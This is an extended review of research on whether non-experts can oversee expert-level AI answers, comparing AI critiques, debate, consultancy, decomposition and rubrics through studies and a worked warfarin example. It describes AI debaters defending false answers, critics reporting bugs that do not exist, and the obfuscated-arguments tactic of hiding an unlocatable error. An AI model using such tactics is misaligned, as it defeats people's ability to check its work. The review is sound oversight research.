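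*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a useful citation. A woman with poorly controlled asthma has a racing heart. A model without tools recommends adenosine, the usual first treatment. The same model with tools looks up whether adenosine is safe in asthma, finds a guideline that advises against it, and correctly recommends verapamil instead. A doctor who sees these steps can directly check the crucial one, whether the guideline advises against adenosine in asthma.

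Yan and colleagues found that in 84 percent of 315 cases, three physicians preferred the reasoning that showed tool use. But using tools may also have improved the reasoning, so the preference doesn't show that seeing the steps helped the physicians judge. In some cases, a physician still ranked a wrong answer from the model with tools as the one they would most readily adopt.

### Teaching before judging

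If readers lack the background to check an explanation, a short lesson beforehand might help more than a longer explanation. *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning* (Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis of 493 studies, mostly of children and students, provides the best evidence on this. It found that people who knew more before a course or lesson also tended to know more afterwards (a correlation of .53). They would still have been ahead if nobody had learned anything, so the correlation doesn't mean that they learned more.

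Simonsmeier and colleagues therefore looked separately at gains, measured as a share of what each person still had left to learn:

normalised gain = (score after − score before) / (maximum score − score before)

Prior knowledge was, on average, almost unrelated to this gain (−.06), but results varied greatly between studies. Where the teaching included written instruction, people who already knew more gained more (.22). This result comes from an exploratory analysis, but it gives reason to doubt that written explanations will bring non-experts up to the level of experts.

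Nine of the studies randomly assigned some learners to a preliminary lesson, which lasted from five minutes to three hours. Having had the lesson correlated with later knowledge at .39 (with a wide confidence interval, .13 to .61), which for groups of equal size corresponds to a difference of about 0.86 standard deviations. This is much larger than the small effect that building knowledge had on reading comprehension in the 2025 meta-analysis, but the later tests may partly have measured what the preliminary lesson had taught. None of the nine studies measured how much learners gained from the main lesson, and their tests measured knowledge rather than the ability to find errors.

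An evaluator of the warfarin answer might need only a very short lesson. Learning that drugs can cause bleeding by affecting clotting factors, platelets or the stomach lining gives the evaluator three things to check instead of one. A lesson on vitamin K alone might worsen the evaluator's judgment. Simonsmeier and colleagues note that even correct knowledge can hinder people by directing their attention to features that mattered before.

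So someone has to know which lesson the evaluator needs. A company with thousands of questions about blood thinners could pay a pharmacist to write one lesson and reuse it. That is much less practical when every question is about a different subject. A model could write a lesson for each question, but it would probably leave out whatever it had overlooked in its answer.

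## Do critiques and debates between AIs help people who lack the knowledge?

A model that explains its own answer will probably leave out whatever it overlooked, so researchers have tried having a second AI criticize the answer. This works well when evaluators can check the criticism against a text in front of them, but it helps less when they lack knowledge of the subject. In a 2026 experiment on unfamiliar science and technology, people who had read a debate between two AIs picked the true statement out of two 58 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

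### Recognising a flaw instead of finding it

Critics could help because people can confirm a flaw more easily than they can discover it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, give the example of software: "verifying a bug in code is easier than finding bugs". A non-expert reading the warfarin answer has no reason to think about platelets, but if a critic objects that ibuprofen weakens them, the reader can look up that claim in a minute. A critic can also point out omissions, which readers rarely notice.

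AI critics sometimes object to correct answers too. An evaluator who can't tell a sound objection from an unsound one will trust the critic instead of the answer. In a debate, the AI defending the answer can reply to a bad objection. Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate between AIs in 2018, argued that it would reward honesty if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

### One question, debated and then discussed with a consultant

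Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI or person argues for one answer. Suppose the question is whether someone on warfarin should take ibuprofen or paracetamol for a headache. Under their rules, an invented debate might go like this:

1. The judge reads the question and gives each answer a probability, say 50 percent.
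2. The debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's. One argues for ibuprofen because it does not act on vitamin K, and adds that paracetamol can strengthen warfarin's effect. The other argues for paracetamol because ibuprofen weakens platelets and can make the stomach bleed.
3. The judge revises the probabilities and asks which danger matters more for a single headache.
4. The paracetamol side replies that paracetamol strengthens warfarin only after several days of regular use. The ibuprofen side replies that ibuprofen's effect on platelets wears off within about a day.
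5. The judge gives final probabilities or asks for another round.

In a consultancy, a coin toss decides which answer the consultant must defend. If that answer is ibuprofen, the judge hears the argument about vitamin K. The judge will probably learn about platelets only by asking whether ibuprofen could cause bleeding in some other way, a question that is hard to think of without knowing some pharmacology.

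Michael and colleagues scored judges with the formula

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge continued the debate. A judge who stops at once with 50 percent scores −1. One who stops at once with 90 percent on one answer scores −0.15 if it is right and −3.32 if it is wrong, so it pays to admit uncertainty. Each debater's score is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to that debater's answer.

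### Critiques of summaries and code

Saunders and colleagues asked people to list the faults in short summaries of longer texts, and people listed about 50 percent more when they had AI-written critiques. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to spot. People found it 45 percent of the time with the critiques and 27 percent without. They don't seem to have accepted the critiques blindly, since the writers of these summaries judged 71 percent of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73 percent of the unassisted ones. But everyone had the original text, so the critiques mostly made up for limited attention rather than missing knowledge.

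In a later study of code, reviewers missed bugs partly because they lacked knowledge. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT, and paid other contractors to review the programs. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques, caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the reviewers writing fewer comments, then to gaps in their knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

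CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms. So experienced programmers could reject some of the false reports. People who can't program might not be able to, and the study did not include any such people.

Even the contractors who rated the critiques had help from a description of the known bug, and they agreed with one another more when they had that description. McAleese and colleagues preferred planted bugs partly because contractors may struggle to check a critique that makes obscure claims.

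### Debates about a story the judge can't read

The first experiments with debate were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues showed people an argument for a right answer and one for a wrong answer about a text they had not read in full. The arguments did not help. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they found that adding a round of counter-arguments did not help either.

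Michael and colleagues used longer exchanges about science-fiction stories. The debaters had the whole story and could reveal short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The judges saw only these passages and the arguments. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a similar design with AI debaters and selected the most persuasive of 16 versions of each argument.

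| Debaters or consultants | Judges' accuracy after debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People, mostly experienced debaters (2023) | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | 88% | 78% |

Khan and colleagues' judges were right 60 percent of the time when they saw no arguments. An AI judge became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when they made consultants more persuasive. GPT-4 may have done poorly in 2023 because it quoted much less new evidence than the human debaters did.

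Michael and colleagues also examined why judges went wrong. In about half of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong judgment, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. An opposing debater would have had a strong incentive to quote that evidence. In the debates that judges got wrong, the most common problem was that the honest debater had used the evidence poorly, and better debaters could correct this.

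### A quotation and a specialist premise

Hiding a story from judges conveniently makes them less informed than the debaters, but not having read a story is different from lacking expertise. A genuine quotation settles what happens in the story, because nothing outside a work of fiction can contradict it. Judges also know what they need to interpret the passage, such as how people behave when frightened or lying.

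In medicine, a judge who knows that a quotation is genuine would still have to know whether the source is current, whether it applies to the patient and whether it leaves out another danger.

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Otherwise, they write, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right. They tested this with an AI judge, which was less accurate when the debaters could argue but not quote, and most accurate when they could only quote, so the debaters' own arguments helped the wrong side.

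In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared AI models on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. Debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

### Judges who don't know the science

Carro and colleagues' own study is closer to the situation of a non-expert evaluator. They ran five experiments on ten topics in science and technology, such as 3D-printed organs and mirror-image molecules, and kept the responses of 507 of the roughly 690 people they recruited. Each person first chose between two general statements, for example that people have built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound, or that they have not. They then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the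 1970s, or that it merely funded research and gave up. After a debate or consultancy with Claude Opus 4.5, most participants chose between the same two specific statements again.

Among the 92 people in the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, a statistically significant gain. Among the 80 people in the consultancy experiment, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

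The debate judges started below chance because Carro and colleagues wanted about half of them to hold the false general belief, and randomly dropped some responses where necessary to achieve this. Judges who began with that belief improved from 20.0 to 44.4 percent correct, so they were still wrong more often than right. The rest improved from 61.7 to 70.2 percent. The size of the overall gain therefore depends on the mix of judges. The final overall accuracy of 57.6 percent is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 47 to 68, which includes 50.

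The numbers of people who changed their minds are more informative than the averages. They can be worked out from the published percentages:

| | Wrong judges who switched to the right statement | Right judges who switched to the wrong statement |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

A consultant could persuade judges of the right answer or the wrong one about equally easily. Debate corrected a similar share of the judges who were initially wrong but misled far fewer of those who were initially right. This is good evidence that the judges could tell true arguments from false ones to some extent when they saw both.

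In another experiment, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same general topic. They were right 58.4 percent of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, because accuracy was similar in the main debate experiment. With samples this small, that similarity is weak evidence of transfer.

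The questions had only two options, the participants couldn't look anything up, and no domain experts checked the statements, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to an evaluator who can use a search engine to judge a long medical answer.

### Disputed health claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people with strong opinions on COVID-19 (34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics) to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. The AI debaters and consultants could cite sources. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with consultancy.

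Sceptics gained seven points from debate and five from consultancy. They ended up 4.7 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but this difference was not significant. The advantage of debate was much clearer among people with mainstream views and followed the same pattern as in Carro and colleagues' experiment. These people corrected a little over 40 percent of their wrong answers in both set-ups, but they abandoned 36 percent of their right answers after consultancy and only 13 percent after debate.

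Consultancy does badly in these experiments partly because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer about half the time. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that judges were right 84 percent of the time when the consultant defended the right answer and 37 percent when it defended the wrong one. If judges responded the same way to a more reliable consultant, consultancy would lead to more correct verdicts than debate once the consultant was right more than about 70 percent of the time. But judges would still accept most of its wrong answers, so debate could remain the better way to catch errors.

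### Adding up several judges

Carro and colleagues also combined the judgements of people who had read the same debate. They formed 72 groups of three after the experiments ended, so the members of a group had not voted together.

| Share of groups that were right | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by each judge's confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

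Both gains were significant. Most of the improvement came from the debate, and voting added a little. Across the three experiments that supplied the votes, about 59 percent of individuals were right after the debate. If three people with that accuracy made independent errors, their majority would be right about 63 percent of the time, almost exactly the observed figure. Weighting votes by confidence changed the result by only two groups out of 72.

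Among groups in which most members had started from the false general belief, only 44 percent were right after the debate, even with weighted voting. In a separate experiment, 127 people discussed the question in small groups after reading the debate. The discussion made almost no difference to their accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before and 62.2 percent after.

### Why results for AI judges differ

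Debate might also help AI judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models, with the weaker model in each pair judging the stronger one's solutions to programming problems and logic puzzles. Debate was significantly better than consultancy for three pairs, where the judge's false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and made no difference for the other two.

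Debate had more mixed effects on Carro and colleagues' AI judges. When the judges had no assigned starting beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 also got worse, though not significantly.

The two studies gave AI judges different tasks. Carro and colleagues made one debater defend a false statement, and the judge had little to rely on beyond facts it already knew. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with a solution if it found nothing wrong. Their judges could also work through the program or puzzle themselves, because they were given all the information they needed.

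In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judges checked less when they had a critic. One of these judges showed signs of checking in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but people who can't check a specialist's claim could plausibly defer in the same way.

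Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit. If the same is true for people, a single good critique may be a better use of their time than a long debate.

### What a judge still has to know

In one of Carro and colleagues' debates, one debater says that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, while the other insists that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner. Anyone who has heard of Concorde can settle this immediately, but other readers see two confident statements that contradict each other.

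*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar dependence on prior knowledge in conversations with a single AI. True and false arguments were equally persuasive to people with little confidence in their initial answer. False arguments were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident in the correct answer. However, confidence is a poor measure of knowledge, since 45 percent of the answers people gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong.

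A judge can assess a debate without knowing the answer in advance, but needs a way to check a disputed point without trusting a debater. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, formalize this idea in a mathematical model. In the model, a check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the AI responds. A request for clarification does not count. The model also allows for people making mistakes when they carry out a check, which is more likely if they lack expertise or the check is demanding. Zhang and colleagues have not tested the model on people.

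For the warfarin question, looking up the official patient leaflet is a useful check, even though nobody can put an exact number on its reliability, but asking the ibuprofen side to explain platelets again would not help. Without a leaflet, the judge would have to weigh two real dangers, and everything the ibuprofen side said in the invented debate was true. The judge would need to know that a stomach bleed on warfarin can be life-threatening and that an occasional dose of paracetamol adds little risk.

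Debaters can also leave out something that matters. The judges in Khan et al. and Carro et al. read debates between two copies of the same model. If neither copy thinks of an exception to a rule, the judge has to think of it unaided. A debater may also suspect that an argument is wrong but be unable to say where.

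## Does breaking a text or a question into small parts remove the need for expertise?

Splitting a technical text into small parts makes it easier to check, because the evaluator has less to read and remember at a time, but it doesn't replace expertise. A one-line claim about a drug can be as hard for a non-expert to judge as a whole page, and some errors are harder to see when each part is read alone. An expert can put some of the missing knowledge into a checklist, but the people using it still need judgement when an answer doesn't fit the list.

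### One answer, split in three ways

Decomposition can mean splitting a finished text into claims, splitting a question into smaller questions for different people or AI models, or scoring an answer against a checklist, which graders call a rubric. These practices demand different things of an evaluator, as the warfarin answer shows. Split into claims, it becomes:

1. Warfarin blocks the recycling of vitamin K.
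2. The liver needs vitamin K to make clotting factors.
3. Ibuprofen does not act on vitamin K.
4. Ibuprofen is therefore a better choice than paracetamol for the headache.
5. It helps to eat a steady amount of green vegetables.

Four of the five claims are true, so an evaluator who scored the answer by its share of true claims would give it 80 percent. The list does help, because the evaluator is more likely to look up the dangerous recommendation when it has its own line. A logical reader might also notice that claim 4 doesn't follow from claim 3, but correct answers have similar gaps. "Paracetamol does not weaken platelets, so it is a better choice than ibuprofen" also assumes that nothing else about paracetamol matters more. An evaluator needs knowledge of the drugs to tell which gap hides an error. The list also leaves out prolonged use of paracetamol, as the answer did.

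Someone could instead split the patient's question into three: how warfarin prevents clots, whether ibuprofen acts on the same process, and whether paracetamol does. Three people might correctly reply that warfarin works through vitamin K, that ibuprofen does not act on vitamin K, and that several days of regular paracetamol can strengthen warfarin's effect. A fourth person combining these replies could reasonably recommend ibuprofen. All four did their part well, but the person who split the question never asked what else can make a patient bleed.

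For a rubric, a pharmacist would write down in advance what a good answer does:

- It advises against ibuprofen.
- It recommends paracetamol for an occasional headache.
- It tells the patient to contact the clinic before taking paracetamol for several days.

A non-expert can see that the warfarin answer fails on all three points, including the omission. Grading is harder when an answer uses unexpected wording. For example, an answer that warns against "anti-inflammatory painkillers" deserves credit for the first point, but the grader has to know that ibuprofen is one to see this.

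### Less to read at once

Proponents of decomposition hope it will let people supervise work they could never judge as a whole. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person splits a hard question into easier ones that an AI model can already answer, then combines the answers. Developers train the model to produce the combined answer directly, and the improved model helps with harder questions in the next round. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on algorithmic tasks, so their results don't show whether people can split up a medical question well.

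*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where splitting a question would work very well. One AI writes a large change to a program, and a second AI objects that a certain function returns the wrong value. The two trace the function and narrow their disagreement to a single call to a software library, then to which version of the library the company runs. A person can look up the version without understanding the rest of the program.

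Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used decomposition to train a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels, averaging more than 100,000 words. Software cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of summaries until only one remained. People judged each summary against its source, either a passage or a set of earlier summaries. Without this method, people would have had to read whole books, and each judgement would have cost more than 50 times as much.

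To test the final summaries, the researchers had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate its summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15 percent scored 5, but on average they were much worse than summaries written by people. Ratings for whole books were also lower than those for any of the smaller tasks, because errors from each level accumulated.

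Some errors came from the splitting itself. The model summarized a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which a man asks for the heroine's hand as a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that he was asking for a dance. Wu and colleagues also point out that the final summary may miss a major theme, such as love or resentment, when a book builds it up through small details that are each too minor for a chapter summary.

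Novels use ordinary language, and these evaluators lacked time rather than specialist knowledge. The experiment is good evidence that decomposition reduces how much evaluators have to read, but it can't show that a non-expert could supervise a summary of pharmacology research in the same way.

### Judging one step without the rest

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people could evaluate an argument when each saw only one step. One person read a film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, and supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations. A second reader added quotations as counterevidence. Judges who had not seen the review then rated single steps, such as whether the quotations supported a subclaim. Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

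With its best settings for combining the judges' ratings, Ought accepted ten of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, for an overall accuracy of 69 percent. Judges who saw only the main claim did about as well as guessing. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the results, and the judges disagreed so much that the choice mattered a lot. With the settings Ought used to study its mistakes, it accepted nine false claims, a false acceptance rate of 36 percent instead of 4 percent.

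In eight of those nine cases, the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. In fact, the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing reader could not point out the missing evidence, because the rules allowed only quotations.

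Almost anyone can understand a film review, so these failures had little to do with specialist knowledge. Ought suggested letting opponents explain their objections, which would have helped here. In a technical argument, the judge would also need to know whether the objection was right.

### Forty steps, one of them false

Even a careful checker can produce weak evidence about a long argument. Suppose an argument has 40 steps and is either sound throughout or has exactly one false step. A checker catches a false step 60 percent of the time and wrongly flags 2 percent of sound steps, and these errors are independent. The chances of at least one flag are:

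- for a sound argument: 1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55 percent
- for a flawed argument: 1 − 0.40 × 0.98³⁹ ≈ 82 percent

If half of all arguments are flawed, a flag raises the chance of a flaw only from 50 to 60 percent (0.818 / (0.818 + 0.554) ≈ 0.60). An argument with no flags still has a 29 percent chance of being flawed (0.182 / (0.182 + 0.446) ≈ 0.29). In about a quarter of the flawed arguments that receive a flag, the checker flagged only sound steps.

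A second checker can help in two ways, depending on how the two verdicts are combined:

| Rule for flagging a step | Flawed arguments flagged | Sound arguments flagged | Chance of a flaw after a flag | Chance of a flaw after no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 82% | 55% | 60% | 29% |
| Either of two checkers | 97% | 80% | 55% | 14% |
| Both of two checkers | 37% | 2% | 96% | 39% |

Requiring both checkers to flag the same step makes flags very reliable, but most flawed arguments pass. Accepting a flag from either checker catches nearly every flawed argument but also flags four in five sound ones.

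The table assumes that each checker has an independent 60 percent chance of catching the false step. If neither checker knows the fact that makes the step false, each will treat it like any other step and flag it 2 percent of the time. One such checker would flag 55 percent of arguments whether or not they were flawed, so the flags would not help identify the flawed ones.

### Proofs in self-contained blocks

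Proofs are better suited to splitting than most texts because each step should follow from stated premises. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had an AI model rewrite proofs as self-contained blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checked the blocks one at a time.

In one competition proof, an early result establishes that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later step uses this result as if it meant that all nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. Someone reading the whole proof may have forgotten the exact wording of the early result by then, but a block places it right next to the step that misuses it.

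When the model checked 16 AI-written research proofs in blocks, it found 66 percent of the 24 errors that mathematicians had identified, compared with 54 percent when it checked whole proofs. About the same share of its objections were correct either way. The difference is only about three errors, but the blocks also helped with 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake. In those papers, roughly 40 percent of the known errors still went unnoticed after eight attempts. On competition problems, grading each step in isolation worked less well than grading blocks that included the necessary premises.

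*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested AI checkers on 21 research-level proofs. The table gives averages over three runs with the same underlying model.

| What the checker did | Flawed proofs caught, out of 10 | Sound proofs accepted, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the whole proof | 8 | 7.3 |
| Checked one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
| Checked one step at a time and justified every outside result | 10 | 8 |

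One proof contained false mathematics written in a rigorous style, on a subject where the model's knowledge was weak. The whole-proof and sentence-by-sentence checkers both accepted it. The most thorough checker rejected it because it had to prove each outside result or find a precise source for it.

This strictness also led the checker to reject three sound proofs. One relied on a convention specialists take for granted, that the groups in question are "linear", which the checker did not assume. When Sun supplied the reference solution, the checker accepted the proof.

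The sample is tiny, and sentence-by-sentence checking was right just as often overall, on 18 of the 21 proofs. Another model judged all 21 correctly after a simple instruction to look for flaws, although Sun suspects that its training data included discussions of the problems. Still, the individual cases show that splitting helped the checkers keep track of a long proof, which is a matter of memory and attention. A checker also needed knowledge from outside the proof to reject the false mathematics and accept the unstated convention.

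### A flaw that nobody can locate

A judge can read all 40 steps of a short argument, but in a debate about a much longer one, the judge sees only a few steps and relies on the opposing debater to pick out a false one. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a serious problem with this plan, which they call the obfuscated-arguments problem. When they had people debate physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knew it was there.

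A simple example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, so it has factors other than 1 and itself, but finding them is extremely hard. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no such factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one would be able to factor the number. The debater can keep splitting the range into smaller pieces, and almost every piece a judge examines will contain no factor, just as the debater said.

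The same thing can happen with the 40-step argument if neither debater knows which step is false. A judge who examines one step at random has a 1 in 40 chance of picking the false one and, having picked it, a 60 percent chance of recognising that it is false, so the chance of catching the flaw is 1.5 percent.

Judges can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones may have to be long too. Barnes and Christiano argue that an expert is often justifiably 90 percent confident in a claim but can't, in a reasonable time, write out an argument a layperson could verify step by step. Experts rely on concepts they trust partly from experience, and an argument that avoids those concepts may have a completely different structure. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that a version simple enough for people to judge may be far too long for even an AI to produce.

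Barnes and Christiano also found that judges often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a single step for the honest side to win, which the two researchers consider unreasonable to ask. Even then, if 40 independent steps are each 99 percent likely to be true, there is only a 67 percent chance that all of them are.

### Betting on the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate in which nobody has to find the false step. A "prover" splits its claim into subclaims, and an "estimator" estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The two repeat this on ever smaller subclaims until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

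In the last round, the prover's reward is

s × (h − p)

where p is the estimator's probability, h is 1 if the person judges the subclaim true and 0 if not, and s is +1 if the prover called p too low and −1 if the prover called it too high. The estimator gets the opposite amount.

Suppose that one of 40 subclaims is false and neither AI knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 39/40 (0.975) probability of being true and still maintain that the overall conclusion is false, because exactly one subclaim must be false. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and calls its probability too low, it gains 0.025 in 39 cases out of 40 and loses 0.975 in the other. The gains and losses cancel out, so on average the prover gains nothing by hiding the flaw.

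Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can achieve this in general, at least on average, without much more computation than the prover uses. (An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the paper's six authors found and fixed.)

The method guarantees that a correct argument will win only if the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its subclaims cause only small doubts about its conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, where ρ should be small. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be overturned before the majority disappeared, which gives a ρ of 4. In a 40-step chain where any false step ruins the conclusion, ρ is 40, so a 1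 percent doubt about each step can become a 40 percent doubt about the conclusion. A prover with a correct but unstable argument may lose and have to find a more stable one.

The proof also assumes the person's final judgement is correct. If the last subclaim is that ibuprofen weakens platelets, the person still has to know this or be able to look it up.

### Parts that still call for judgement

Some questions can't be reduced to parts that are easy to judge. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses plans to have AI agents research whether the next AI system is safe. Part of the work would be deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether another model secretly pursues its own goals. Experts could disagree about this even after reading every detail of the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting a question is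 still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is true in this kind of research.

Their other concern is how to combine the parts. Suppose ten studies each double the odds that a system is safe, starting from even odds. If the studies are independent, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1, leaving about a 0.1 percent chance that the system is unsafe. If all ten depend so heavily on one assumption that they amount to a single study, the odds are only 2 to 1, and the chance that it is unsafe is 33 percent. Evaluators who each read one study carefully might find nothing wrong. Someone has to notice that the studies share an assumption, which may take more expertise than checking any single study.

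### Expert rubrics in other hands

With a rubric, an expert has already decided what matters. For *PRBench* (2025), a test of AI models on finance and law, experts wrote criteria that each included all the information a grader would need. Writing good rubrics takes scarce expertise. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, calls expert rubrics the bottleneck and reports that AI-written rubrics have so far fallen short of them in comparisons.

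An experiment with AI judges suggests how much an expert's knowledge contributes to grading. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six AI judges grade answers to 12 questions from Taiwanese national exams. Lin measured how much of the variation in scores came from the answers rather than the judges, on a scale where 1 means the judges are interchangeable. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference (0.880 with both, 0.888 with the official answer alone). When Lin also removed the official answer, the figure fell to 0.628 and the judges gave higher scores.

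These judges probably already knew a lot of school mathematics and science, so the result may not apply to people who know little about a subject. Near-experts seem able to mark answers adequately with a good mark scheme, at least in school exams. In *Who should mark our science exams?*, Pointer found that markers of GCSE science, which pupils in England take at about 16, appeared equally well suited to marking biology, chemistry and physics.

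Evidence from medical exams is more mixed. According to *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations*, trained non-physicians agree well with physicians when they score students against a checklist, but they agree poorly on who should pass and misclassify up to 25 percent of students. The review suggests that they may lack the medical knowledge to give credit for some of the questions a student asks. In *Agreement between simulated patients and faculty*, specialists gave 32 trainees an average mark of 49.2 for communication skills. Examiners from other fields gave them 53.7, and the people who played the patients gave them 65.2. The specialists may have given lower marks because they noticed more faults, but their marks aren't necessarily more accurate.

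Two recent studies of AI and emotional support also had experts and non-experts rate the same qualities. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, the median kappa between crowdworkers and experts was only 0.33, and crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of 21 qualities. *What Users Cannot See* reports kappas of 0.53, 0.51 and 0.41 between lay people and experts on three qualities. Experts agreed with one another more than that on the first two qualities but not on the third. Neither study concerns technical text, and some of the disagreement may come from careless rating, so they are only indirect evidence that a rubric does not enable non-experts to judge as well as experts.

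Breaking a text or question into small parts removes the need for expertise on some parts but not others. *Exposía* (2026), a study of students' research proposals, sorts its criteria by the knowledge they require. Anyone can count pages, and a good academic reader can judge the language, but only an expert can decide whether a theoretical framework is relevant. Items within one medical exam can differ just as much. *ChatGPT for automated grading of short answer questions in mechanical ventilation* (2025) reproduces an item that almost anyone could grade, because it gives one mark for each of four listed ways to support a patient's breathing. Another item gives partial credit for an option that is not on the list "but which is still reasonable", and only someone who knows intensive care could judge that.

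Detailed rubrics don't remove the need for expertise. *DEER* (2025), a test of AI-written reports, concluded that non-experts could miss subtle errors and omissions even with a detailed rubric, so it added expert guidance for each task. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), the cases physicians found difficult were often plausible answers that left a medication limit or an emergency threshold implicit. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), two physicians judging AI answers against the same criteria agreed on 75.6 percent of items (kappa 0.51). A non-expert who disagrees with one physician on a quarter of the items may therefore do no worse than a second physician.

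An expert who writes a rubric before seeing the answers also can't foresee every mistake. An answer could advise against ibuprofen, recommend paracetamol and mention the clinic, but give ten times the safe dose. It would meet all three of the pharmacist's criteria, and a non-expert who trusted the rubric would give it full marks.

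## How reliable are experts when AI writes at the edge of their own knowledge?

Hiring specialists solves the problem of missing background knowledge when AI writes about what they already know. But models now also write research mathematics, where even a specialist may never have seen the argument before. Experts who check such proofs usually agree on which ones fail, and they notice faults that most readers would miss. But they have also overlooked errors that AI checkers later found, and in one review they reported an error that did not exist.

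### Ten problems and thirty referees

In the First Proof project, mathematicians give AI systems problems from their own unpublished research. The project's second batch, in June 2026, was the first test in which mathematicians formally graded AI answers to research-level problems absent from the models' training data, according to Castelvecchi's *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (2026).

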